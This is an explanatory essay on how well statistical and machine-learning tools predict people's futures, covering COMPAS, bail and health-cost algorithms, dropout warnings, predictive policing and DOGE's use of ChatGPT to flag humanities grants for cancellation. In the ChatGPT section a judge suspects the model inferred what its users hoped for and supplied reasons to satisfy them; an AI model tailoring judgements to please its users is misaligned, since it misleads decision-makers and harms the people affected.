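More cases reduce only the estimation error. More facts about each person can reduce the spread in outcomes, but they also make the averages harder to estimate, because fewer people share the same record. With 12,942 yes-or-no variables, there are far more possible records than people who have ever lived. This helps explain the Dutch result, in which millions of extra records improved the averages a little, while a single question about people's plans distinguished individuals whose register records looked the same.

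Some evidence is more favourable to prediction. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany. Given part of a history, it predicted the next type of event correctly 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for the best older method. It got both the event and the person's age right in 35.3% of cases, against 15%. This is a clear improvement, though some of the events follow a set order, such as leaving military service after joining it, which makes them easier to predict.

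Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, made more accurate predictions with a different type of data. In 1969, eleven-year-olds in a British study of people born in one week of 1958 wrote short essays imagining their lives at 25. Wolfram used a language model to turn the essays into numbers and combined them with genetic data and teachers' assessments. Together these explained 38% of the differences in how far the children eventually got in education. When he used only ordinary survey variables, the accuracy fell to about the level of the Fragile Families Challenge. So 0.2 is not a fixed limit, and some outcomes are more predictable with the right information. But few welfare agencies hold childhood essays or genetic data, and educational attainment builds up over many years, unlike a layoff or an arrest.

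### COMPAS against the public

Many US courts already use forecasts of this kind. One of the most widely used tools is COMPAS, owned by a company now called equivant. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, a study of criminal risk tools, describes how it works. After an arrest, defendants answer 137 questions, including whether a parent has ever been in jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The software gives a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, labelling 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Critics have accused it of making different errors for Black and white defendants, but a simpler question is how accurate it is for anyone.

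In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, with people who had little or no experience of criminal justice. They recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge, and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. Participants guessed whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula that used only age and number of previous convictions did nearly as well as COMPAS.

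Equivant, the company that makes COMPAS, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items concern a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. That is a fair correction to the claim that COMPAS wastes 137 inputs, but it doesn't make the score any more accurate.

A stronger objection is that the experiment made the task unusually easy for people. Participants saw only a few relevant facts and learned after every guess whether they had been right, whereas a judge reads long, messy files and may never find out what happened. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 645 participants and varied these conditions. They also asked participants to predict a less common outcome, rearrest for a violent crime.

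| | Any rearrest (48% of defendants) | Violent rearrest (11% of defendants) |
|---|---|---|
| People told the result after each guess | 64% correct | 83% correct |
| People not told | 62% correct | 60% correct |
| COMPAS | 65% correct | 89% correct |
| Guessing "no" for everyone | 52% correct | 89% correct |

The first column confirms Dressel and Farid's result. In the second, people did far worse than COMPAS, especially without feedback, because they kept overestimating the danger even though the researchers had told them the base rate. But COMPAS was only as accurate as a program that predicts nobody will be violent. Accuracy is a poor measure here, for the same reason that it made the fraud detector in the first section look better than it was.

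Lin and colleagues also checked how well people and formulas ranked defendants by risk. For one set of cases from a southwestern state, in which 9% of defendants returned to prison, they gave participants ten extra facts about each person, such as employment and drug use. The half that participants rated riskiest included 58% of those who returned, compared with the 50% expected from picking half at random. The riskiest half according to the LSI-R, a commercial tool, included 74%, and the researchers' own formula reached 80%. The extra facts improved the formula's rankings but barely improved the participants' rankings.

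The two experiments are compatible, although Scientific American reported that researchers behind the earlier one disputed the later one's findings. People can match a formula when someone has already reduced the case to the few facts that matter, but they do worse than the formula when they have to pick out those facts themselves. Neither experiment tested judges, who might do better than online volunteers or might only be more confident.

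### Why formulas usually beat experts

Research comparing formulas with trained experts goes back nearly a century. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) begins its history of this work with the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who studied parole in Illinois in the 1920s. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age and work history, and gave each man one point for every factor in his favour. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

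Burgess then compared the method with two prison psychiatrists' forecasts for 1,000 men. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep to his parole, the first was right 85% of the time and the second 80%. When they expected a violation, the first was right 30% of the time and the second 51%. The points system was right 86% of the time when it predicted that a man would keep to his parole and 51% when it predicted a violation. It also produced a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could say they were uncertain.

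In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered this and about a dozen other comparisons in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and concluded that formulas were seldom worse than experts and often much better. Later reviews had similar results. In a 2000 review of 136 comparisons, cited by Recht, formulas were clearly ahead in 46%, experts were clearly ahead in under 6%, and the rest were close. In a 2006 review of 48 comparisons, formulas did better in 52% and experts in 10%.

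Recht accepts these findings but argues that they follow almost automatically from how researchers compare experts with formulas. Researchers give both the same information, allow only a few possible answers and count which is right more often on average. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend. Someone who predicts "no" for all of them is right 70 times. An expert who correctly estimates that about 30 will reoffend, but can't tell which ones and picks 30 at random, is right only about 58 times. The expert can do better than the formula only by noticing something that the record leaves out.

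The same holds if the forecaster gives probabilities. Under the Brier score, a common penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast and what happens, a forecast of *p* for every prisoner in a group where a share *q* reoffends has an average penalty of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so the best possible forecast is the group's rate. A formula built from past cases estimates that rate, provided future prisoners behave like earlier ones.

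Recht calls this a rigged game. That seems too harsh for an institution that makes thousands of similar decisions, because the average then corresponds to real people it has jailed or released. But his argument does limit what can be concluded from Meehl's finding. The finding applies to questions with a few fixed answers, and is of little help with open-ended ones, such as what would help this person stay out of trouble. The formula also becomes less accurate as the population changes, and Recht notes that medical risk scores can remain in use for decades after they have stopped working well.

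Experts sometimes notice things that an algorithm misses. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) presents a method for finding where such knowledge helps. The method groups cases that look the same to any algorithm of a given type, then checks whether the expert can still tell them apart. In a test on chest X-rays, physicians did not beat the algorithms overall, but their judgement improved the prediction for nearly 30% of patients, and the method could identify those patients in advance. However, a collapsed lung is already present when a doctor examines the patient, whereas a parole board has to predict behaviour that has not happened yet.

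### The defendants nobody observed

The strongest modern case for using a formula in court comes from New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on past bail cases and simulated letting it decide who went to jail before trial. According to Lundberg and colleagues' summary of the estimate, the city could have jailed about 40% fewer people with no increase in crime, while reducing racial disparities.

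Such a simulation has to work with incomplete evidence, because a court can learn whether someone a judge released was arrested again, but not what someone the judge jailed would have done outside. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge talks to them, releases 60 who seem settled and jails 40 who seem agitated. Six of the 60, or 10%, commit a crime. A model trained on those 60 will give all 100 a risk of 10%. The court's records can't show whether that is right for the other 40, because they were in jail. If agitation doesn't predict crime, the estimate is correct, and releasing them would lead to about four more crimes. If it does, and their true rate is 30%, releasing them would lead to about 12.

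Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges. Courts assign cases to judges more or less by chance, so both kinds of judge see similar defendants. If a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants and a lenient judge releases 80, researchers can check the model's estimate against how the additional 20 behave. The method works only up to the release rate of the most lenient judges. Researchers cannot use it to learn about people whom every judge would have jailed, though those people matter least to a policy of jailing fewer people.

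The simulation also assumes that the court does what the model recommends. Courts have usually given the score to a judge, who may ignore it, and the effects have been much smaller than in the simulation. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that releases rose only slightly and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial in which a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment for some defendants but not for others. The first analysis, by Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), found that providing the assessment made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to defendants' later behaviour.

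These studies do not refute the New York estimate, because they tested different scores in different places and left the decision to the judge. But they do mean that nobody should expect jailing to fall by 40% just from giving judges a score. A legislature that wanted the simulated gains would probably have to require judges to follow the formula, and the evidence that this would work still comes mainly from a simulation.

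### When is "better than people" good enough?

Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to ask whether a model is accurate enough for the decision, whether it beats a simple model or an expert, and whether any gain is worth the cost. Sellers of risk scores tend to focus on the comparison with experts. How much that comparison matters depends on what the institution would do without the score.

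Bail is a good case for accepting a mediocre formula. A judge has to release or jail the defendant today and, with or without software, has to guess what the defendant would do if released. If a tested formula ranks defendants by risk better than the judge does, ignoring it means jailing more harmless people for the same amount of crime. Even a formula that is wrong a third of the time is worth using if the judge is wrong more often.

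This argument is much weaker when the institution could manage without a forecast. A child-protection agency can respond to signs of harm instead of ranking every newborn by the risk of abuse, and a tax authority can choose some of its audits at random. Here the alternative to a bad prediction by software is no prediction, so it does not matter that a caseworker would have predicted even worse. The same goes for adding years to a sentence because of crimes a person might commit later. With 65% accuracy, the court would be wrong about roughly one defendant in three, and the fact that members of the public do no better hardly justifies the longer sentences.

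As with the welfare systems, whether a model is accurate enough to use also depends on the consequences of a mistake. The eviction model was weak, but it was accurate enough to direct rent support, though not nearly accurate enough to justify refusing someone a tenancy.

When a forecast is worth having, the evidence favours starting with a short formula and adding complexity only if a test on new cases shows a clear gain. In the Fragile Families data, added complexity usually improved predictions very little, and in Broward County two facts about a defendant, age and past convictions, predicted reoffending nearly as well as a commercial product. A short formula is also easier to challenge. A defendant can check their age and list of convictions for errors, but someone who has answered 137 questions for a proprietary system may not know which answers affected the score.

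## Why can an accurate system still decide wrongly?

A very accurate system can still decide wrongly because an institution has to choose which outcome to forecast and what to do about the people the system identifies. It can get either choice wrong without lowering the system's measured accuracy.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use risk scores to help choose patients. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such scores to about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used scoring products, using records from 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

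The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict what their care would cost the following year. It did not use race, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, the following year's care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

But the hospital wanted to find sick patients, and cost measures only the care people receive. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work, childcare and lower trust in doctors. An accurate forecast of spending therefore made Black patients look healthier than equally sick White patients. At the score where the software automatically flagged people for the programme,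 Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those flagged. The researchers then simulated a correction, replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share to 46.5%. A real product shouldn't be expected to match that figure, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a hospital can't know in advance. The new models the researchers trained on the same data are a fairer guide. Black patients made up 14.1% of those flagged by a model that predicted cost and 26.7% of those flagged by one that predicted active chronic conditions.

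The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to try predicting a mixture of health and cost. Black patients were still sicker than White patients with the same score, but the gap was 84% smaller.

This repair was possible because the hospital had records of illness as well as cost. Courts have records of arrests and reports but not of crime itself, so a tool that accurately predicts rearrest will reproduce any bias in whom the police arrest. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to help decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment, has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues note that it predicts foster care placement and repeat referrals, which depend on what neighbours and officials do as well as on how parents treat their children.

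### Knowing who is at risk without knowing what helps

In 2012 Wisconsin's education department began estimating how likely students in grades 5 to 8 were to finish high school on time. Its Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 facts about students and their schools, including test scores, family income and race, to label each student low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) checked these labels against what happened to about 215,000 students.

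The system sorted students well. About 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and just under 70% of the high-risk group. To find out whether the high-risk label helped, the researchers compared students just above and below the cutoff between moderate and high risk. These students are nearly identical, so any gap in their graduation rates should come from the label and whatever the school did in response. Those labeled high-risk graduated about 5 percentage points more often, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the real effect could have been zero. The comparison also covers only 1,888 students near the cutoff, so it can't show whether students at much higher risk gained more.

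Perdomo and colleagues suspect that schools had too little guidance and money to act on the scores. An earlier randomised trial of warning systems in 73 schools was also disappointing. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but suspensions and low grades had not.

A risk score also can't distinguish between people who have the same risk but need different help. Wang and colleagues give the example of two students who are equally likely to drop out, one because of poor grades and the other because of a planned move to another city. Tutoring might keep the first in school but would do little for the second. Sometimes the best remedy doesn't require a score. Reminding defendants of their court dates reduces missed hearings, whatever their predicted risk.

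An agency could try to predict who will benefit from help instead of who is at risk. This is harder because it requires evidence of how similar people fare with and without the help. It also depends on staff using the predictions. Liu and colleagues describe a pilot in which some employment caseworkers saw which training programme would probably help each jobseeker most, but largely ignored the advice.

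In Wisconsin, schools may not have needed individual scores to direct help. The state is so segregated that a model using only facts about schools and districts identified students for extra help about as well as the full system. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach was "much more actionable", since the state can put money and training into schools it knows are struggling. The argument assumes that help works about equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate. Perdomo and colleagues also warn against applying the argument to places with a very different social geography, such as New York City.

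The individual scores were also too pessimistic for everyone, especially White students. Among students who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, White students received a score of about 0.35 and non-White students about 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White students first, although both groups were at equal risk.

### Better forecasts or more help?

An agency with money to spare can improve its forecasts or pay for more staff to see people. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two with a ratio:

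prediction-access ratio = gain from seeing more people ÷ gain from better prediction

Each gain is the increase in the share of the worst-off people whom the agency finds. If the ratio is 2, expanding access is the better choice unless it costs more than twice as much as improving the forecasts.

Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off fifth of a population and has enough staff to interview a fifth of the population. It chooses whom to interview using a model with an R-squared of 0.25. If outcomes and errors both follow bell curves, the agency finds about 44% of the worst-off fifth. Raising R-squared by 0.2, to 0.45, would increase that to about 54%. Raising the share of people interviewed by 0.2, to two fifths, would instead increase it to about 69%. The extra interviews improve the result by more than twice as much as the better model does, although doubling the number of interviewers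 may well cost more than twice as much as improving the model.

In this mathematical model, small improvements in prediction matter most when forecasts are nearly useless or nearly perfect. Most social forecasts lie between these extremes. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested the idea on records of 274,515 German jobseekers, using a model that predicted the length of unemployment with an R-squared of 0.15. Interviewing the quarter of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment would reach 56% of those who stayed out of work for over a year. To reach three quarters of them, the employment service would have to interview about 40% of all jobseekers. Choosing whom to interview with a much simpler model, which fitted on one sheet of paper, would reach only slightly fewer of the long-term unemployed.

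These calculations treat a false positive as harmless, which is reasonable for an offer of job advice but not for a fraud investigation. They also leave out timing. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) shows mathematically that an agency can do worse by waiting for more data. The people at greatest risk tend to lose their homes or leave school first, so by the time individual forecasts have improved, it is too late to prevent this for many of those who were easiest to identify.

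### Forecasts that produce their own evidence

Some police departments use software to forecast where crime will happen and send patrols there. The patrols then discover crimes, which go into the records that the software uses for its next forecast.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and residents of each report five crimes a week. The police have one spare patrol, which they always send to the district with more recorded crime. The patrol discovers three more crimes a week in whichever district it visits. By chance, district A starts with 52 recorded crimes and district B with 48.

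| | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 52 | 48 | 52% |
| After 10 weeks | 132 | 98 | 57% |
| After 52 weeks | 468 | 308 | 60% |

The patrol never visits B, so nobody learns that it would have found three crimes a week there too. The forecast that A will record more crime comes true every week, so a police chief who checked the software against the department's own records would conclude that it was never wrong.

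The growth depends on how the department sends out patrols. If it divided many patrols between the districts in proportion to recorded crime, residents' equal numbers of reports would slowly pull A's share back towards half. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) analyses a model in which a district's chance of getting a patrol equals its share of recorded crime. It finds that if the records contain only crimes that patrols discover, a district with slightly more crime than another eventually gets almost all the patrols. Reports from residents weaken this effect but don't remove it. The problem should therefore be worse for drug possession, which police mostly find by looking, than for burglary, which victims tend to report. The paper proposes giving less weight to crimes discovered in places that police visit often.

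Evidence is mixed on whether crime forecasts are useful. The journalists Sankin and Mattu (2023) checked 23,631 forecasts that the company Geolitica, formerly PredPol, made for police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%. Patrols might have prevented some predicted crimes, but the department said it had rarely used the forecasts. Because each forecast covered a small area for a single shift, even a good method would often have missed. It is therefore more useful to compare the forecasts with those of police analysts, as Mohler and colleagues (2015), several of whom had ties to PredPol, did in trials in Los Angeles and Kent, England. Their software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. Forecasts can therefore be better than an analyst's and still be wrong nearly every time, which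 makes them a poor reason to suspect anyone in the area.

An accurate prediction can also hide danger if acting on it changes the outcome. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model which learned that patients with asthma were less likely than others to need readmission. The pattern was real because hospitals often put these patients in intensive care, where they received better treatment. A doctor who sent them home because of the low score would remove the care that had kept their risk low. *Prediction Performativity and Potential Outcomes* calls this kind of forecast self-defeating, in contrast to self-fulfilling forecasts, such as a prediction of unemployment that helps to keep someone out of work.

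### Forecasts that move or grow old

Courts across the United States use the Ohio Risk Assessment System, although its developers built and tested it on a small sample of defendants in Ohio. As with the Public Safety Assessment, its scores can overstate the danger defendants pose in places with less crime, even if it still ranks them correctly from lowest to highest risk.

Suppose developers build a tool in a county where 20% of defendants with the top score commit a violent crime if released. In a county with a tenth as much violence, the figure might be 2%. The top scorers may still be the most dangerous defendants in both counties, so the tool would pass a test of its ranking. But if a judge in the second county jailed everyone with the top score, 49 people who would not have committed a violent crime would be locked up for every one who would, compared with four in the first county.

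Time has a similar effect, and retraining on new data can't entirely prevent it. Wisconsin retrained its dropout model every year, but could only use data from students who had reached graduation age. The model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 therefore relied on students who had been in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016, long before the pandemic closed schools. In early tests, the system scored 0.86 on the ranking measure that Epic used for its sepsis tool, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.80 on later students, which is still respectable.

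Lenders face changing economic conditions as well as the selective labels problem. The online lender Upstart has warned that it cannot be sure its models will predict repayment accurately in a bad economy. Lenders most need accurate predictions then, and borrowers they wrongly reject have the fewest alternatives.

### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues argue that problems like these are too common to treat as separate accidents. They use "predictive optimization" to describe systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. The definition excludes police software that makes forecasts about places and fixed rules such as those Indiana used for welfare. They collected 47 examples from 387 articles, reports and other documents, then chose eight with serious consequences and enough documentation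 to study.

| System | What the user wants to know | What the system predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Danger of releasing a defendant | Rearrest or a missed court date |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster care or repeat referrals |
| HireVue | Job performance | Success after hiring, measured differently by job |
| EAB Navigate | Risk of dropping out of college | Enrolment or graduation by a set date |
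| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Risk of suicide | Whether someone assessed the user as high risk |
| Optum ImpactPro | Medical need | Health-care costs |
| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy |

"Against Predictive Optimization" lists seven recurring flaws in systems that use predictions to make decisions about people. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions, the system may be built to predict the wrong outcome, and its training data may not match the people it is used on. Social outcomes are also hard to predict, as the Fragile Families Challenge showed. The other three flaws are unequal error rates between groups, the difficulty of appealing decisions, and people gaming the system.

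A score can produce unequal error rates even when it means the same thing for everyone. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60% of those with a high score reoffend and 20% of those with a low score do. In the first group, 50 people have high scores. Of the 60 who don't reoffend, 20 have a high score, a false positive rate of 33%. In the second group, only 20 people have high scores. Of the 72 who don't reoffend, 8 have a high score, a rate of 11%. When groups reoffend at different rates, developers can't in general equalise both the meaning of a score and the false positive rate, so they have to choose between two reasonable ideas of fairness.

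Appeals are difficult because people rarely know how a system scored them. A fault in the Allegheny tool once produced wrong scores for some families, who had no way to find out. Making appeals effective would take staff and time, which would reduce the savings that developers promise. People can also game some systems. The COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal", and most people can guess which answer gives a lower risk score.

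Wang and colleagues looked for all seven flaws in all eight systems and found at least some evidence in every case. This finding is weaker than it sounds because they counted evidence from similar systems and their own analysis as partial evidence, and they did not measure how much harm each flaw does. A minor mismatch between target and goal counts the same as one that halves the number of sick Black patients who get help.

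At present, campaigners and journalists usually have to show that a system is harmful after an agency has started using it. Wang and colleagues want developers and agencies to justify a system before they use it, and offer 27 questions for them to answer. They would demand more justification from governments than from companies, and more when a decision imposes a burden or leaves people no alternative. A travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday would have little to prove. The 2023 draft called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", while the abstract of the 2024 journal version uses the milder phrase "fail on its own terms".

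### Does every way of rationing help have the same flaws?

An agency with 100 housing vouchers and 1,000 applicants has to turn 900 people away whether or not it uses software. The usual alternative to scoring applicants is to choose them by category, such as veterans or families below the poverty line. In a defence of scoring that Wang and colleagues discuss, Johnson and Zhang argue that these categories are crude and that officials seldom test whether they achieve anything. Organised groups can also lobby for a category of their own.

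Most of the seven flaws also apply to categories. Poverty is only a proxy for need, an income limit can become outdated, and people can adjust their earnings to stay below it. Wang and colleagues accept much of this, but reply that agencies could test their rules and that a simple points formula often predicts about as well as machine learning. They also think categories have a political advantage, and use the first US Covid vaccinations as an example. States gave early priority to health workers, partly because of their exposure and partly in recognition of the risks they had taken. A score for the risk of death would have left out what society owed them. People could also understand the order of priority, argue about it and estimate when their turn would come.

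The argument for using predictions to ration treatment is strongest when capacity is fixed, as a dispute over surgery shows. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues proposed in 2015 that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, could use predicted mortality to decide who gets hip and knee replacements, since a patient who dies within months gains little from one. By their figures, delaying surgery for the riskiest 10% of patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations but also delay 38,533 operations for people who would have survived. Wang and colleagues object that the forecast would be wrong for nearly 80% of the patients whose surgery was delayed. But if surgeons can perform only a fixed number of operations, each delay lets someone with a better chance of survival go first. The objection is much stronger if surgeons can treat everyone, because most of the delays would then hurt patients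 without helping anyone else.

Ranking people can create large gaps between groups even when every prediction is correct. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, analyse agencies that serve people in order of priority category. Suppose two groups each have 100 people in need, with 30 of the first group and 10 of the second in the most urgent category. With 100 places, the agency serves everyone in that category and allocates the remaining 60 places at random, so about 56 people in the first group get help and 44 in the second. Cutting the number of places to 40 reduces those figures to 30 and 10, which raises the first group's advantage from about 1.3 times to 3 times. That may be fair if the categories reflect real need, but any bias in them will matter much more when places are scarce. An agency can limit the effect by reserving some places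 for every category, but it will then turn away some of the most urgent cases.

The reply about rationing therefore defeats a blanket objection to scores only for decisions that involve rationing. It does little to defend a score that helps a judge decide whether to jail someone or a county decide whether to investigate a family, since neither has a quota to fill. Where help is scarce, Wang and colleagues are right to put the burden of proof on those who want to introduce a score, because the people introducing it have the data and the applicants don't, but it would be inconsistent to exempt the old rules. A housing authority that wants to replace its categories with a score should have to show that the score directs vouchers to people who benefit more from them, and an authority that prefers to keep its categories should have to test them in the same way.

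## What happens when a language model makes the decision?

To build a risk score, developers have to collect past cases, choose an outcome to predict and fit a formula, and each step leaves something for critics to examine. With a general-purpose language model, an official can paste in a file, type a question and get a decision with a reason attached, without collecting any data or saying what a correct answer would be.

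In two US cases from the spring of 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used language models to help decide what to cut. President Trump had created DOGE that January to reduce federal spending. DOGE staff used ChatGPT to help select humanities grants for cancellation, and a DOGE engineer wrote a script that used an OpenAI model to find dispensable contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Losing a research grant is usually less serious than losing a welfare payment, but these cases are unusually well documented because a lawsuit forced the government to hand over its spreadsheets in the first and the engineer published his code in the second.

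### 1,162 questions for ChatGPT

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for research, archives, museums and public education. Expert panels, agency staff and a council of private citizens normally review an application before the agency's chair decides. The NEH almost never took back a grant it had awarded. Judge Colleen McMahon, in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), cites an official with about twenty years at the agency who could recall only "a couple" of terminations, which involved recipients who had broken the terms of their grants.

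In January 2025, executive orders required agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders on March 12. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or assessed humanities research. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

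Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and include an explanation, all in under 120 characters. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the organisations that sued, counts 1,162 descriptions in Fox's spreadsheet (ACLS, 2026).

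ChatGPT received only these short descriptions, not the applications or the reviewers' comments, which Fox and Cavanaugh had not read either. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Some of the projects ChatGPT linked to DEI had no obvious connection to it.

| Project | ChatGPT's reason for answering yes |
|---|---|
| Restoring the oldest Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the period |
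| Digitising Boston Pops concert broadcasts from 1958 to 1979 | Sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
| Building a whaling museum exhibit around a whale skeleton | It aims to create an inclusive experience |
| Writing a history of how the plastics industry changed city regulations | It describes the industry's influence on officials |

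The wording of the question explains much of this. "At all" sets almost the lowest possible threshold, and a yes-or-no answer leaves no way to report a weak connection. The whaling museum's own description contained the word "inclusive", which was apparently enough. McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred what Fox and Cavanaugh were hoping for and gave reasons to satisfy them. That may also have happened, but the question would probably have produced many strange answers anyway.

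ChatGPT did not link every project to DEI. It did link a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, from the Second World War to Afghanistan, because the series recognised their contributions. It cleared a project that invited veterans and others in West Texas to discuss literature about war, because the project "focuses on veterans". The projects differed in other ways, but ChatGPT's reasons suggest that ethnicity determined its answers.

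### How the answers became cancellations

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings. According to ACLS, he simply marked every grant that staff had flagged as involving DEI. The resulting lists went to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, who did not know that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons on them.

McDonald objected to some of the cancellations anyway. On April 1 he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for ending a grant where the stated reason showed no DEI component, but added that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and Fox sent most of the termination letters the next day, over McDonald's name and from an address outside the agency. One version said that the recipients' grants no longer served the agency's priorities and failed to comply with the grant terms. It mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, so recipients could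 not dispute the reason in the spreadsheet.

The government cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. McMahon found that it had ended 1,057 of them because of a supposed link to DEI. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists, including around 400 that had no DEI label. It spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden and marked roughly 97% for cancellation.

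A more accurate model probably would not have saved many grants. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list to keep, but DOGE also cancelled nearly all the grants without a DEI label. It would probably have cancelled the grant for the Boston Pops recordings even if ChatGPT had correctly found them unrelated to DEI. ChatGPT's main contribution may have been to supply a separate written reason for each grant, which made a mass cancellation look more like a case-by-case review.

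Some recipients had already given up other income. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who had a $60,000 grant to write about the theft of antiquities from a temple, said the NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her university job. Benjamin Holtzman, a historian, said his grant barred him from teaching while it lasted. DOGE's lists showed how much money each grant had left, but its question to ChatGPT did not cover how cancelling a grant would affect the person who held it.

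### Why the court ruled the cancellations unlawful

McMahon decided the case on May 7, 2026, without a trial because she found the essential facts beyond dispute. Her first ground was that DOGE had no power to cancel the grants. Congress had given authority over NEH funding to the agency's chair, not DOGE, and the executive orders described DOGE's role as advisory. McDonald later claimed that he had been the final decision-maker, but his April 1 email contradicted that claim.

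She also found that the cancellations violated the right to free speech. The government can choose what to say in its own name, and Congress can limit what a programme pays for. But NEH grants support the speech of private scholars, and she held that the government could not withdraw them because it disliked the views it thought they expressed. Cancelling grants for their association with the Biden administration was unlawful for a similar reason.

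The third ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination. Hundreds of ChatGPT's reasons were based on the race, religion, sex or other protected trait of the people a project was about. Fox defended some of them. When asked why a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an 1873 attack on Black Americans, counted as DEI, he said it was "focused on a singular race." Congress had told the NEH to support work reflecting American diversity, including the culture of minority and tribal communities, so DOGE was treating something the law encouraged as a defect.

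Government lawyers denied that DOGE had selected grants by protected traits, but McMahon found that the evidence plainly contradicted them. They answered the free speech claim by arguing that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. She rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the lawyers could name a grant that Fox had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT's reason for linking it to DEI. She compared the government's argument to a lawyer blaming software for the invented cases that fill a brief he filed.

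The cancellations would have been unlawful even if ChatGPT had classified every grant correctly. A model that identified every project about Black history would have given DOGE a more exact list of grants to cancel on unlawful grounds. Odd results such as the whale skeleton are good evidence of carelessness, but the court would have reached the same conclusion without them.

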